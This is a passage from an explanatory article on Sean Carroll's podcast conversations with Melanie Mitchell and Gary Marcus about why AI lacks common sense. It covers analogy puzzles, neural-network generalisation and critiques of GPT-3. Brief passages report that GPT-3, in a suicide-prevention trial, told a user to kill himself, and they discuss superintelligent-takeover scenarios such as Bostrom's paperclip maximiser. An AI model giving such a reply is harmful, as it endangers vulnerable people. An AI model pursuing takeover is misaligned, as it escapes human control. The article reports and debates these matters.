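# Sean Carroll's Mindscape conversations with AI skeptics Gary Marcus and Melanie Mitchell

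## Carroll's starting point and the 2019 conversation with Melanie Mitchell

Sean Carroll is an American theoretical physicist and philosopher who has hosted Mindscape, a podcast of long interviews with guests from many fields, since 2018. He interviewed the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell in October 2019 and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus in February 2022. He talked with both about why machines lacked common sense, the everyday knowledge of objects, causes and people that humans use without thinking about it. In a solo episode in November 2023, Carroll mentioned both conversations while arguing that language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots, do not model the world as people do. In August 2026 he said that another guest had shifted his view.

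Carroll is a physicalist. He holds that minds are wholly physical, so a machine could in principle have one. Earlier in 2019, he told the AI researcher Lex Fridman in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Sean Carroll* that artificial consciousness was possible but probably not close, since nobody yet understood what consciousness was. His doubts about AI therefore concern particular methods and dates.

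Symbolic AI builds intelligence from explicit symbols, variables and rules that people can read. Deep learning trains a many-layered network of simple connected units by adjusting the strengths of the connections, called "weights", to reduce the network's errors. Nobody writes the network's rules, and they are hard to work out afterwards because there are millions or billions of weights. Symbolic AI led the field for decades, until deep learning overtook it after about 2010.

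### Mitchell's book and the history of overpromising

Mitchell was the guest on Mindscape episode 68, *Melanie Mitchell on Artificial Intelligence and the Challenge of Common Sense*, released on 14 October 2019. She was a professor at Portland State University and an external professor at the Santa Fe Institute, which studies complex systems. Her doctoral adviser was Douglas Hofstadter, whose book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* drew many readers to AI, including the young Carroll. When she graduated in 1990, AI's reputation was so poor that someone advised her to write "intelligent systems" on her CV instead, she recalled on the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Melanie Mitchell*.

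Mitchell's new book, *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans*, grew out of a meeting at Google about five years earlier. The company's AI people had invited Hofstadter to speak, and Mitchell went along. He told them that AI terrified him. He was less afraid that machines would take over than that "cheap tricks" would easily produce the things he found most profound in people, above all Chopin's music. He had some reason to worry, because the composer David Cope had written a program that imitated Chopin by fairly simple statistical pattern matching. When Hofstadter tried it out on an audience of composers and theorists at the Eastman School of Music, they could not tell which piece was the real Chopin. The Google engineers were confident that human-level AI was getting close. Mitchell was neither terrified nor confident, and decided to find out how far the field had got.

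Part of her answer was historical. The perceptron, which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built in the 1950s, is a distant ancestor of today's networks. It takes in numbers (say, whether each pixel of an image is lit), multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and outputs "yes" if the sum passes a threshold. The weights start out random, and a learning rule shifts them slightly after each wrong answer. Rosenblatt made big promises about it. Around 1970 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, who favoured symbolic AI, proved that a perceptron could not learn certain things, however much data it was given.

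A textbook example is deciding whether two pixels are the same. Call the weights *a* and *b* and the threshold *t*. With both pixels dark, the sum is 0 and the output should be "yes", so *t* must be below 0. With only one pixel lit, the output should be "no", so *a* and *b* must each be no greater than *t*. Their sum is then at most 2*t*, which is below *t* because *t* is negative. But with both pixels lit, the output should be "yes" again, which requires *a* + *b* to be above *t*, so no choice of weights works. The solution was to add a "hidden" layer of units between input and output, and to use an algorithm that works out how much each weight contributed to an error. Minsky and Papert had doubted that such an algorithm could exist, but back-propagation does this, and deep learning still uses it.

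Two years after the episode, Mitchell's *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) described the perceptron as part of a longer cycle of booms ("AI springs") and collapses in funding ("AI winters"). In 1958 the New York Times reported that the US Navy expected Rosenblatt's machine to walk, talk, reproduce itself and be conscious. In 1960 Herbert Simon, a founder of symbolic AI, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. A winter followed in the 1970s. The boom of the 1980s rested on expert systems, which were programs made of rules that human specialists provided. These programs broke down in unfamiliar situations because the specialists had relied on common sense that they never thought to write down, and another winter followed.

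Mitchell traces the cycle to four mistakes. People assume that success at a narrow task is a step toward general intelligence. They assume that what is easy for humans will be easy for machines. They treat intelligence as something that happens in the brain alone, without the body. And they are misled by the words they use to describe what programs do. She calls such words "wishful mnemonics," a term from the computer scientist Drew McDermott. He complained in 1976 that a programmer who names a routine UNDERSTAND has assumed what he should be showing, and would do better to name it G0034 and see whether anyone is still convinced. The names of benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare systems, can mislead in the same way. When a program outscores people on a "reading comprehension" dataset, headline writers announce that computers read better than humans, although the program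 may have scored by exploiting statistical quirks of the questions.

Mitchell had already complained to Carroll that the surest way to publish in AI was to beat everyone else on a familiar benchmark dataset, with no obligation to explain why the new system did better. Carroll said that researchers were turning into deep-learning networks themselves, then wondered whether science had ever been different.

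The history is good evidence that people in AI forecast badly, but weaker evidence that AI will disappoint, because some of the bad forecasts, including Minsky and Papert's, were pessimistic. Mitchell told Fridman that she would not have expected the brute-force approach of big data and huge networks to get as far as it had, and that she could be wrong about its limits.

### What a network has learned

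Mitchell gave more specific evidence about the deep learning of 2019. She described an experiment in which researchers trained a network to recognise fire trucks, then pasted fire trucks into pictures upside down, sideways or up in the sky. The network misclassified them. A second experiment used Breakout, an Atari game in which the player slides a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. The AI company DeepMind had trained a program to play it using only the pixels on the screen, and the program became better than any human. When a different group moved the paddle up by two pixels, the program could not play at all.

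Both experiments change something that makes no difference to the concept. A fire truck is still a fire truck upside down, and a paddle is still a paddle two pixels higher, so a system that had the concept should perform as well as before. If it fails, its earlier success must have come from some other feature that accompanied the concept in the training data. Carroll already knew the idea from reading that image recognisers depend on texture more than people do, so they classify a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant.

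Such tests do not show whether the method or the training data is at fault. A network trained on thousands of images of upside-down trucks might well have passed, and Mitchell acknowledged in 2021 that researchers still disagreed about whether more layers and more data would be enough.

Some much newer systems still fail the same kind of test. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) compared models' answers to real riddles with their answers to questions that sound like riddles but contain no trick. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 answered 98.8% of the riddles correctly but only 30.1% of the plain questions, mostly because it kept looking for a trick. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored lower on the riddles (81.3%) but higher on the plain questions (61.6%). Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro largely avoided this mistake, so it is not inevitable for language models.

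### If ABC becomes ABD

Mitchell's research was on analogy, the ability to see that two different situations are the same in some important way. She regards it as the root of much human thinking. For her doctorate, she wrote a program that solved letter-string puzzles, a simplified domain that Hofstadter had devised for studying analogy. Carroll brought up an example from her book: if ABC changes to ABD, what should PQRS change to?

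Most people say PQRT, taking the rule to be "replace the last letter with the next one in the alphabet". But the answer could also be PQRD, if the rule is "replace the last letter with D", or PQRS, if the rule is "turn every C into a D", since PQRS has no C. If the rule is "turn any string into ABD", the answer is ABD. All of these rules fit the example. People still agree very consistently on PQRT, and Mitchell was content to define the right answer as the one people give.

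Carroll connected this to the Duhem–Quine thesis in the philosophy of science, which, as he put it, says that infinitely many theories fit any set of data. For example, the formula *n* + *c*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)(*n* − 3) gives 1, 2, 3 for the first three terms whatever the value of *c*, because the second part is zero each time. The fourth term is 4 + 6*c*, so the sequence continues with 4 if *c* is 0 and with 100 if *c* is 16. One of Carroll's mathematics professors hated "guess the next number" questions in admissions tests for this reason. Carroll replied that they were really science questions, because they ask for the kind of pattern that the world tends to contain, and some patterns are better candidates than others. He said that knowing which ones was exactly the common sense that computers lacked.

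If he was right, a machine that reliably answers PQRT has picked up some of the human sense of which patterns are natural. But it might also give that answer just because its training data contained many alphabets.

In 2019 Mitchell rated AI as much less advanced in language than in vision. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022) gave a large new set of puzzles like hers to OpenAI's GPT-3 and 57 undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles. GPT-3 did better than the students, with 1.76 times their odds of a correct answer, and tended to do worse on the same types of problem as they did. Some puzzles required generalizing the rule: if ABCD becomes ABCE, then IIJJKKLL should become IIJJKKMM. Each added generalization roughly halved GPT-3's odds of success and cut the students' by about a third.

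Hodel and West (2023) soon objected in *Response*, using a version of the fire-truck test. They made up a new alphabet, and GPT-3's accuracy fell sharply while people's stayed high. In one such alphabet, which begins X Y L K W B F Z T N J R Q, XYLK becomes XYLW, so TNJR should become TNJQ. The abstract rule is the same, but remembering the ordinary alphabet no longer helps.

Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, did this on a larger scale. They shuffled between 2 and 20 letters of the alphabet, or replaced the letters with symbols, and tested three GPT models and more than 250 people recruited online. The percentages of correct answers, averaged over all the alphabets, were:

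| Stretches of the rule | Humans | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4 | 48.8 | 35.0 | 45.2 |
| One | 35.8 | 33.3 | 17.5 | 27.1 |
| Two | 31.7 | 19.4 | 13.1 | 21.9 |
| Three | 26.0 | 16.0 | 7.8 | 19.5 |

On the simplest puzzles, people did about equally well whatever the alphabet, while the models did worse as the alphabet got stranger. Both people and models did badly on the harder puzzles, so those rows are weak evidence about who reasons abstractly. GPT-3 looks level with people in the second row partly because it wasn't tested on that row's symbol puzzles, which people found very hard. The online recruits also did better on the ordinary simple puzzles than the California students had, which makes GPT-3's original victory less impressive.

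Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) answered an early version of this work in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*. Solving a puzzle in a shuffled alphabet requires finding a letter's place in a list and counting onwards, and language models were known to count badly. Webb and his colleagues therefore let GPT-4 write and run short programs. It used them to look up the positions of letters, without being told to, and then did about as well as people. They also found that 46% of GPT-4's wrong answers followed some other valid rule, of the PQRD sort, compared with 39% of people's wrong answers in Lewis and Mitchell's first study.

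This is a good reply, and it suggests that GPT-4 had often found the rule but applied it wrongly, although the test with code covered only 120 problems. But counting can't fully explain the errors, because Lewis and Mitchell checked that the models could usually name the letter before or after a given one in the altered alphabets. They also ran a test in which counting hardly matters, using grids of digits with one entry missing, always at the bottom right in the original version. Much as with the Breakout paddle, GPT-4's accuracy dropped from 81.0% to 47.7% when they moved the gap elsewhere, while people's rose from 71.5% to 77.1%. GPT-4 had no trouble saying where the gap was.

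Later letter-string results come from weaker models. *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025) found that Llama-3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, did worse the more the alphabet was shuffled. The newest paper, *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026), tested the small Qwen 3-4B and a model from Google's Gemma family. After two worked examples, both could usually replace a last letter with its successor. Replacing a first letter with its predecessor was harder, and Gemma got the changed letter right only 23.6% of the time, though it got the unchanged last letter right every time. Both models are far weaker than the best models of 2026, so these figures are a poor guide to how the best current systems would handle a shuffled alphabet.

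For stronger models, the closest evidence comes from another kind of puzzle, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), in which the solver sees a few coloured grids before and after a change, infers the rule and applies it to a new grid. In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) tested whether a model that had solved a puzzle could also write the rule as a program, sort valid examples from invalid ones, make up a new example, repair a broken one and work backwards from an output. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 produced the correct grid for 84–89% of the tasks. Those three models and two Chinese ones each passed all five further tests on only 21–58% of the tasks, and the rate fell to 1–8% on 50 newly made tasks.

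Some of that fall is expected, because a solver that passes each of five unrelated tests 90% of the time will pass all five only 59% of the time. Most of the models also ran at low reasoning effort, and Beger and colleagues did not measure how ordinary people would do on the five tests. Even so, the 1–8% is hard to explain by these factors alone. It supports what Mitchell told Carroll about face recognition, that a correct output does not show what the system has learned.

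Mitchell's boldest claim in the episode, that deep networks could not tell "same" from "different" even in the simplest form, has held up less well. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) tested open models on 1,600 grid puzzles sorted by concept. Qwen3.5-27B had the best overall score, 63.5%, but it scored only 36.3% on "same and different", where the top score by any model was 44.1%. An answer counts only if every cell of the grid is right, so those scores are far above chance, and it is no longer true that deep networks cannot make the distinction. Sameness was still among the weakest of the sixteen concepts, alongside counting and ordering.

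### What Carroll already thought

Carroll was already unimpressed by machine victories at chess and Go when he spoke with Mitchell in 2019. He said these games were the most obvious places for a computer to win, much like taking cube roots, and he found it surprising that people, with so little capacity for number crunching, could play them at all. A machine that played soccer or baseball would impress him more. He granted Mitchell's point that AI researchers are tired of hearing that a task stops requiring intelligence as soon as a machine can do it.

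He also doubted that data alone would be enough. He had recently suggested to Fridman that a program for recognising the handwritten digit 3 might do better if it had the concept of three, and by his account Fridman thought this a terrible idea. Mitchell was more receptive, and mentioned Joshua Tenenbaum's group at MIT, whose programs try to recover the pen strokes behind a written character. Carroll then worried that a machine with human concepts might lose its ability to calculate cube roots. Hofstadter had similarly predicted in the 1970s that a truly smart computer would not be able to add fast, because numbers would have associations for it, as they do for us.

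Neither of them saw much hope in listing common-sense facts one by one, as the long-running Cyc project had tried to do. As a middle course, Carroll proposed that programmers give a machine "metaphysics" rather than physics: that there are objects, that objects persist, and that causes have effects. The machine could learn the rest itself, perhaps even the number of dimensions of space. Mitchell thought "metaphysics" was a perfect word for this and said that some groups were already trying it, with good demonstrations that did not yet generalise. The US defence research agency DARPA was funding attempts to simulate a baby's first eighteen months. Many deep-learning researchers thought it was cheating to build anything in. Carroll told her he was "not very sympathetic" to them, because common sense was useful and training on huge datasets would not necessarily produce it.

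So the core of Carroll's later scepticism was in place by October 2019, and some of it predated the interview. Mitchell mostly added evidence and vocabulary.

On other points Carroll was less sceptical than Mitchell. Working AI researchers had dismissed Stephen Hawking's and Elon Musk's warnings about superintelligent machines, but Carroll did not find the dismissals especially convincing. He thought someone immersed in day-to-day difficulties can miss "the possibility of something big going on". He also wondered whether people are more predictable than they like to think, so that a program might soon imitate most of what a given person would say. Near the end, Mitchell said that before a network could explain its answers, it would need concepts and some idea of what counts as an explanation to a human. Carroll, defending deep learning for the sake of argument, suggested that perhaps it could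 learn those too, and that it might be forced to form concepts if researchers counted explanation as part of success. Mitchell replied that someone would have to work out what language the network would explain itself in, which sounded hard to her, though she thought the matter important.

The grid puzzles give a partial answer to Carroll's question. Beger and colleagues found that models often contradicted their own rule on the other tests, even when they had written it out correctly as a program. But Carroll's proposal was about what a network might learn if explanation were part of its training, and tests on finished models cannot rule that out.

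### Why superintelligence worried Mitchell least

Carroll asked Mitchell whether she worried about a superintelligent AI taking over the world. "That's the least of my worries right now," she said. She worried more about fake video and other fake media, surveillance, and companies using unready systems to decide who gets a loan or qualifies for food stamps. Biased data made this worse. Face recognition trained mostly on white men made more errors on African Americans, and attempts to correct such biases tended to reduce accuracy.

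One of her reasons was that superintelligence seemed very far away. The other was that she was not sure the word meant anything. Animal intelligence, including ours, is fitted to a niche, and an animal that does well in one may do poorly in another. She could imagine a machine better suited than people to understanding the foundations of quantum mechanics, but did not know whether to call it superintelligent. Mitchell took the argument further in 2021, against the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Bostrom imagines an enormously intelligent machine that uses up the Earth's resources making paperclips. Mitchell objected that such a machine would have to be brilliant yet lack basic common sense, while everything known about human intelligence suggests that reasoning, emotion, a sense of self and common sense are closely interconnected.

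The objection is weaker than it looks. These things come together in people, but that does not show they must come together in a machine, and Mitchell says only that it is "not at all clear" they can be separated. The danger also does not depend on intelligence being a single quantity. A machine that outdid people at science, planning and persuasion would be a serious matter, and Mitchell allows in her quantum example that machines might surpass us at something as hard as fundamental physics. Her better argument in 2019 was that machines were still far behind people, but it held only as long as that remained true. Carroll, who had defended Hawking and Musk an hour earlier, did not press her on either argument. He asked what superintelligence would even mean, and agreed that it was a very good question.

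## The 2022 conversation with Gary Marcus on the limits of deep learning

Carroll took up common sense again in Mindscape episode 184, *Gary Marcus on Artificial Intelligence and Common Sense*, released on 14 February 2022. OpenAI's GPT-3 was then the best-known language model, and ChatGPT did not yet exist. Marcus is a cognitive scientist who came to AI from child psychology. He earned his doctorate at MIT, taught psychology at New York University and founded two AI companies, Geometric Intelligence and Robust.AI. He and the computer scientist Ernest Davis wrote *Rebooting AI* (2019), about how to build AI that people can trust. In one of the book's cartoons, someone tells a robot to put away everything in the living room, and the robot saws up the couch. Marcus told Carroll that "we have no candidate solution" for the problem this illustrates.

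Marcus called himself a skeptic, but he thinks AI is possible. He said that he loved AI, that people are "meat computers", and that he knew of no principled reason why they should still be smarter than machines in 500 years. Carroll replied that 500 years was a much safer forecast than 20. According to Marcus, people have always said human-level AI was 20 years away, but he allowed that this time it might really be 20, or it might be 50.

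Marcus thought progress had been very uneven. He said it had been exponential in board games but only partial, though real, in vision. One system had confidently called an overturned fire truck on a snowy road a snowplow, since a vehicle on a snowy road usually is one. He said there had been essentially no progress in understanding language.

### Past tenses and the case for hybrids

Children learning English have to work out which verbs take *-ed* and which, like *go*, have past tenses they must memorise. Sometimes they overapply the rule and say "breaked". In 1986 the psychologists David Rumelhart and James McClelland presented a neural network that learned past tenses without any "add *-ed*" rule. Marcus worked on the same problem at MIT with the psychologist Steven Pinker, comparing such networks with real children. In Carnegie Council's *Time for an Honest Scientific Discourse on AI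 & Deep Learning* (2021), an interview published three months before Carroll's, he recalled that the networks were roughly right but generalised in different circumstances from children. In *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* (1998), Marcus cites a test on invented verbs in which Rumelhart and McClelland's network produced "imin" as the past tense of *smeeb* and "freezled" for *frilg*, where an English speaker would say *smeebed* and *frilged*.

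Carroll, who had read about this work, likened regular verbs to symbol manipulation and said the exceptions were more like deep learning. Marcus agreed, and he applies much the same idea to AI more broadly. In his view, networks are good at interpolation, or handling new cases that resemble their training data, but poor at extrapolation, or handling cases that don't. A rule such as *y* = *x* + 2, by contrast, works for any *x*, including one nobody has tried. A self-driving car trained on ordinary roads can change lanes on an ordinary road, but Marcus would not have wanted one in Vancouver on the day of the recording, when it was snowing and he could not see the street.

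Marcus therefore wanted hybrid systems, which combine learned networks with symbolic methods such as search or logic. He complained that people in the field misrepresented him as "that symbolic guy", even though he thought neither approach was enough alone.

### Why the network answers 1110

Carroll then raised an example from Marcus's papers that had "really made me think". It concerns the identity function, whose output is the same as its input. Marcus gives a four-digit version in *Relations between Variables*, a chapter of his book *The Algebraic Mind* (2001). The training examples are 1010, 0100, 1110 and 0000, each paired with itself, and the test is 1111. People answer 1111, but the network generally answers 1110.

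The network has one input unit and one output unit for each digit, with some hidden units in between. After each example, back-propagation adjusts every weight by this amount:

change in weight = learning rate × error signal of the receiving unit × activity of the sending unit

The last digit was 0 in every training example, so the last input unit's activity was always 0 and the weights leading out of it never changed from their random starting values. The network has learned nothing about what a 1 in that position means.

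The output side has a separate problem. An output unit with activity *o* and target *t* has the error signal (*t* − *o*) × *o* × (1 − *o*). The formula doesn't include the other output units, so the three neighbours learning to copy doesn't help the last one. Its own target was always 0, so it learns to output 0 for any input.

For example, suppose the network has no hidden units and training has pushed the last output unit's total input down to −5. The usual activation function turns a total *x* into 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), which here is about 0.007. If the untrained weight from the last input is 0.1, switching that input on raises the total to −4.9, but the output is still about 0.007, so the network's answer is 0.

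Marcus first published the argument in the 1998 paper, using ten-digit binary strings. A network trained on all 1,024 of them learned to copy them. When he trained it only on even numbers, which end in 0, it failed on odd ones, however he varied the learning rate, the number of hidden units and layers, or the order of the examples. He also trained a network to copy all ten digits and then to reverse strings using only even numbers, but it still could not reverse odd ones. A different kind of network, trained on sentences like "a rose is a rose" and "a tulip is a tulip", could not complete "a blicket is a".

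Marcus never called 1110 a mathematical mistake, since the chance of a final 1 in the training data was exactly zero. Carroll repeated a point he had made to Mitchell, that data always fit more than one rule, and Marcus said Carroll was the first person in thirty years to ask him about it. The answer a learner gives therefore depends on which rule it prefers, and Marcus had evidence that people prefer general rules from very early on. In 1999 he and his colleagues played seven-month-old infants two minutes of "sentences" with a pattern such as ABA (*ga na ga*, *li ti li*), then new sentences made of new syllables. The infants paid attention for longer when the pattern changed, for example to *wo fe fe*. This is good evidence that infants generalise beyond the syllables they have heard, but weaker evidence that they use explicit rules to do so, since a statistical learner with suitable biases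 might also manage it.

### What later work found

Marcus was right about the networks he tested. Kopparti and Weyde (2019), in *Factors for the Generalisation of Identity Relations by Neural Networks*, varied the layers, activation functions and data of standard networks that had to detect whether two items were equal. Accuracy on unseen items never exceeded 61%, compared with 50% for guessing. *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks* (2020) includes a worked-out solution for a simple network, which shows that suitable weights exist and that the difficulty lies in learning the rule.

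His claim is harder to defend for deep learning in general. In *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap*, Jeff Mitchell (not Melanie) and Bowers (2021) reran the copying task with five-digit numbers. A standard network got 12% of the odd numbers right, averaged over 100 runs. A convolutional network got 100%. This type of network, long used for recognising images, is almost twenty years older than Marcus's challenge. It applies the same weights at every position, so what it learns about copying the first four digits also holds for the fifth.

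This result also partly supports Marcus. He had said the network failed because it could not tell that all the columns should be treated alike, and the convolutional network succeeds because its designers built that fact in. But they did not have to add any symbols or logic.

Language models use a newer design, the transformer, whose "attention" mechanism compares each piece of text, or token, with the others. In *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?*, Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues (2023) proved that Marcus's criticism holds for fully connected networks, however much data they get, but not for transformers. They showed that transformers can learn to classify patterns such as "same" and "different" and apply them to symbols absent from the training data, if that data is large and varied enough. The proof for transformers covers a simplified one-layer model in which only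 the last layer learns. Copying, Marcus's own task, was harder, and large transformers failed to copy unseen symbols until Boix-Adserà and his colleagues added one adjustable number to each attention unit.

A language model in use rarely meets a token it has never seen. More often it has to use familiar tokens in an unfamiliar arrangement, and the evidence on that is less favourable to Marcus. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) gave Meta's Llama3-70B the infants' ABA and ABB patterns, made from random tokens. After two examples, it completed the third correctly 95% of the time. They traced this ability to three stages inside the model. Early layers mark each token as an "A" or a "B" according to which other tokens it matches, middle layers predict whether A or B comes next, and late layers look up the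 token that currently fills that role. This mechanism, which nobody designed, is close to what a programmer means by a variable.

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, then trained small networks from scratch to find out where such mechanisms come from. In one experiment, half the tokens appeared only as A during training and half only as B, and the test swapped these roles. Networks with a vocabulary of 100 tokens failed, much as Marcus would have predicted, but those with much larger vocabularies passed. Even a plain network with no attention passed when it had 10,000 tokens. Li and Webb conclude that varied data matters more than design. However, their plain network still used a single table of token codes for every position, so it kept some of the sharing that had helped the convolutional network succeed.

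Networks can therefore learn rules of the kind Marcus cared about, given the right data or the right design. Finding variables inside a successful network supports his argument as a psychologist that minds need something like them, but the results go against his argument as a critic of AI that engineers would have to supply them. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) places the networks between the two old camps, because they contain symbolic structure but follow it only approximately.

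### The case against GPT-3

Carroll said he was less impressed by GPT-3 than many people seemed to be, and Marcus thought he might be even less impressed than Carroll. Marcus granted that it was astonishingly grammatical and wonderful as a "surrealist generator", but he regarded it as a giant autocomplete that predicts the next words from the statistics of earlier text without understanding what they are about.

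Marcus's main example came from *GPT-3, Bloviator*, an MIT Technology Review article by Marcus and Davis (2020). They gave GPT-3 the beginning of a story in which you pour a glass of cranberry juice and absentmindedly add a teaspoon of grape juice. The drink looks fine, but you have a cold and can't smell it, and you are very thirsty. GPT-3's continuation ended with your death. Marcus attributed this to words about death often following words about sniffing and thirst, and said that GPT-3 knew nothing about toxicology.

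The example is weaker than he suggested. The prompt reads like the start of a poisoning story, because the drink looks fine to someone who cannot smell it, so death is a reasonable continuation. A system trained to continue text might produce it even with plenty of information about juice. Marcus and Davis also acknowledged that they had run only a few tests. The example does show that GPT-3 was a poor source of advice. Marcus described a more serious case to the Carnegie Council, a trial of GPT-3 for suicide prevention in which a user asked whether to kill himself and the system replied that he should.

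Marcus said GPT-3 was so fluent that readers would not notice when it made things up, such as false claims about vaccines. He attributed both the fabrications and the toxic language to the lack of an internal record of entities and their properties. Users can query a database for the number of people in an age group, he said, but they had no way to query GPT-3 about which people it was discussing, what it had asserted about them, or whether its last remark was toxic. When he asked GPT-3 whether it was a computer and then whether it was a person, it answered yes both times.

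Carroll had once considered interviewing GPT-3 on the podcast with a synthetic voice, but dropped the idea when he concluded that it did not remember the previous question. This slightly overstated the limitation, since GPT-3 could use earlier text that was still in its prompt, which is how it kept the same characters through a script. Marcus complained that it did not form a consistent picture from that text.

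Marcus was right that nobody could query GPT-3 like a database, but that doesn't show it had no internal records to query. His evidence that it had none was mostly its mistakes. Li and Webb describe a 2024 study of other models, in which Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt found that a language model can link a person to an attribute by giving both the same internal label. After reading "Alice friendly Bob tall", the model can use these labels to look up which word belongs to Bob. The labels give it a simple record of entities and properties, although a model can have such a record and still contradict itself.

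### AlphaGo, innate ideas and Cyc

When Carroll listed deep learning's successes at chess, Go and protein folding, Marcus interrupted him. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, combined its networks with tree search, a classical technique that explores possible moves and replies. Marcus said the program would not be nearly as good without tree search. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, relied on careful representations of three-dimensional geometry. He added that OpenAI had advertised a robot hand as solving a Rubik's cube with deep learning, although a symbolic algorithm decided which face to turn and the network only controlled the fingers.

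AlphaGo and the robot hand fit the definition of a hybrid well. AlphaFold is a more doubtful case, because building geometry into a network is not the same as adding search or logic. If any built-in structure makes a system a hybrid, convolutional networks are hybrids too, and almost no success of deep learning could count against Marcus. His underlying point that these systems did not learn everything from scratch holds up better. He had already made it in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), which disputed DeepMind's claim that AlphaGo's successors started as blank slates.

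Carroll asked whether machines could "deep learn our way into common sense". Marcus thought they could learn a great deal, but only within a framework that was there from the start. He connected this idea, with some hesitation, to Kant. His best guess was that humans are born with at least a dozen parts of such a framework. He named space, time, causality, enduring objects, the ability to represent abstractions, the distinction between a kind of thing and a particular example of it (water bottles and this water bottle), and probably some way of weighing costs and benefits. He said the matter was controversial and nobody knew the answer. But he insisted that something can be innate even if it could have been learned, as with a baby ibex, which has no time to work out the physics of slopes while scrambling down a mountain.

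The list closely resembles the "metaphysics" of objects, persistence and causes that Carroll had proposed to Mitchell in 2019, so Marcus was confirming a view Carroll already held. Carroll thought the list might understate the problem, because a machine would also need to know how objects relate to each other, what they are for and what people value. For example, a machine tidying a living room would need to know not to saw up the sofa, because the sofa already belongs there.

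Marcus also defended Cyc, a project Doug Lenat had led for some 35 years and in which Carroll and Mitchell had earlier seen little hope. Marcus admitted that it hadn't succeeded as Lenat had hoped, but thought people had drawn the wrong lesson from it. Cyc had about 1,100 small reasoning programs for different domains. In Marcus's favourite demonstration, which he also discussed in *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), it worked out what Juliet expects to happen when she drinks the potion that will fake her death. That requires reasoning about a person's beliefs about other people's beliefs, and he said nothing in deep learning could do anything like it.

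Marcus himself pointed out that Cyc did not read Shakespeare's text, because Lenat had first converted the play into logical statements. He said a skeptic would object that Lenat had "left out the whole problem". Marcus answered that Lenat had left out a huge problem but had shown that another part would be solvable once someone dealt with the first. This defense is fair but limited, because the omitted part had defeated symbolic AI for decades. Marcus thought a modern Cyc should also include statistical knowledge of what is typical, which Lenat lacked the tools for in the 1980s.

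### What Carroll added

Carroll himself argued that Go and chess are in a sense very simple, because their rules are few and fixed. His impression was that if someone slightly changed how the stones or pieces could move, a champion program could not easily adapt, whereas a human player could, because humans have a more general sense of which positions are strong. Marcus said he "pretty much" agreed, but added that the program could start over and learn the new game. He attributed the difference to closed worlds. A Go program can play itself millions of times without consequence, but a robot cannot learn to prune trees by repeatedly falling out of them.

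Neither of them cited a test of the claim, though Mitchell's example of Breakout with a shifted paddle makes it plausible. But Marcus's qualification matters, because a program that can master the new game after a few hours of retraining has a different weakness from one that can never play it.

Carroll also compared deep learning with the history of astronomy. Years earlier, *Wired* editor Chris Anderson had argued that science no longer needed theories if it had enough data, and Carroll had written one of the replies. Tycho Brahe collected observations of the planets, Johannes Kepler found regularities in them, and Isaac Newton explained the regularities with a theory that reached beyond the data. Kepler found that the square of a planet's year is proportional to the cube of its distance from the Sun. For a circular orbit, Newton's theory gives *T*² = 4π²*r*³/(*GM*), where *T* is the orbital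 period, *r* the distance, *G* the gravitational constant and *M* the mass of the central body. The ratio of *T*² to *r*³ therefore depends on the central body's mass, which observations of the Sun's planets alone could not show. Carroll worried that deep learning had made people very good at the work Tycho and Kepler did, collecting data and finding regularities in it.

Marcus thought that even matching Kepler would be progress for AI. Programs for scientific discovery usually picked from a list of patterns that their designers had supplied, whereas Kepler had to come up with his own. This distinction improves the comparison because it places the difficulty in deciding which quantities and kinds of formula to consider, rather than in fitting a formula.

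Carroll's third suggestion was that a symbolic system should be in charge and use deep learning as a tool for finding correlations. Marcus broadly agreed that symbols need learning systems to connect them to the world, but he did not think GPT-3 could do this, because it offered nothing for a symbolic program to connect to. He compared the attempt to digging a tunnel from both ends without planning where they would meet. Webb and his colleagues later found that GPT-4 solved letter puzzles by writing short programs, which reversed Carroll's arrangement because the network was using symbolic programs as a tool.

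### Present misuse, distant takeover and a CERN for AI

Near the end, Carroll asked whether Marcus shared the worry that AI with different values might take over. Marcus was not worried in the short term. He said machines had no motive to take over and were "frankly dumb right now". Go is a game about territory, but no program had come to want real territory as it got better at the game. He was worried about people misusing existing AI, as when police relied on a faulty identification and someone went to jail. He thought takeover "could be an issue" over a hundred years and was glad that a few people were working on it.

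Marcus's view allows for more danger than Mitchell's did in 2019, and another of his arguments makes that danger look more serious. He said nobody knew how to program any human value into current systems, not even "don't do harm", because a machine can't learn what harm is from a set of labelled pictures. He also wanted machines to become far smarter than people. If both things are true, his reassurance depends mainly on machines staying dumb for a long time.

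To end on an optimistic note, Carroll asked what would happen if everyone listened to Marcus. Marcus said he would set up a "CERN for AI", named after the European laboratory where many countries do particle physics together. Researchers given a large sum of money tend to pursue separate projects, so he would have them all work on building a machine that could read and understand the medical literature, then propose experiments and new treatments.

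## Carroll's 2023 argument that language models do not think like people

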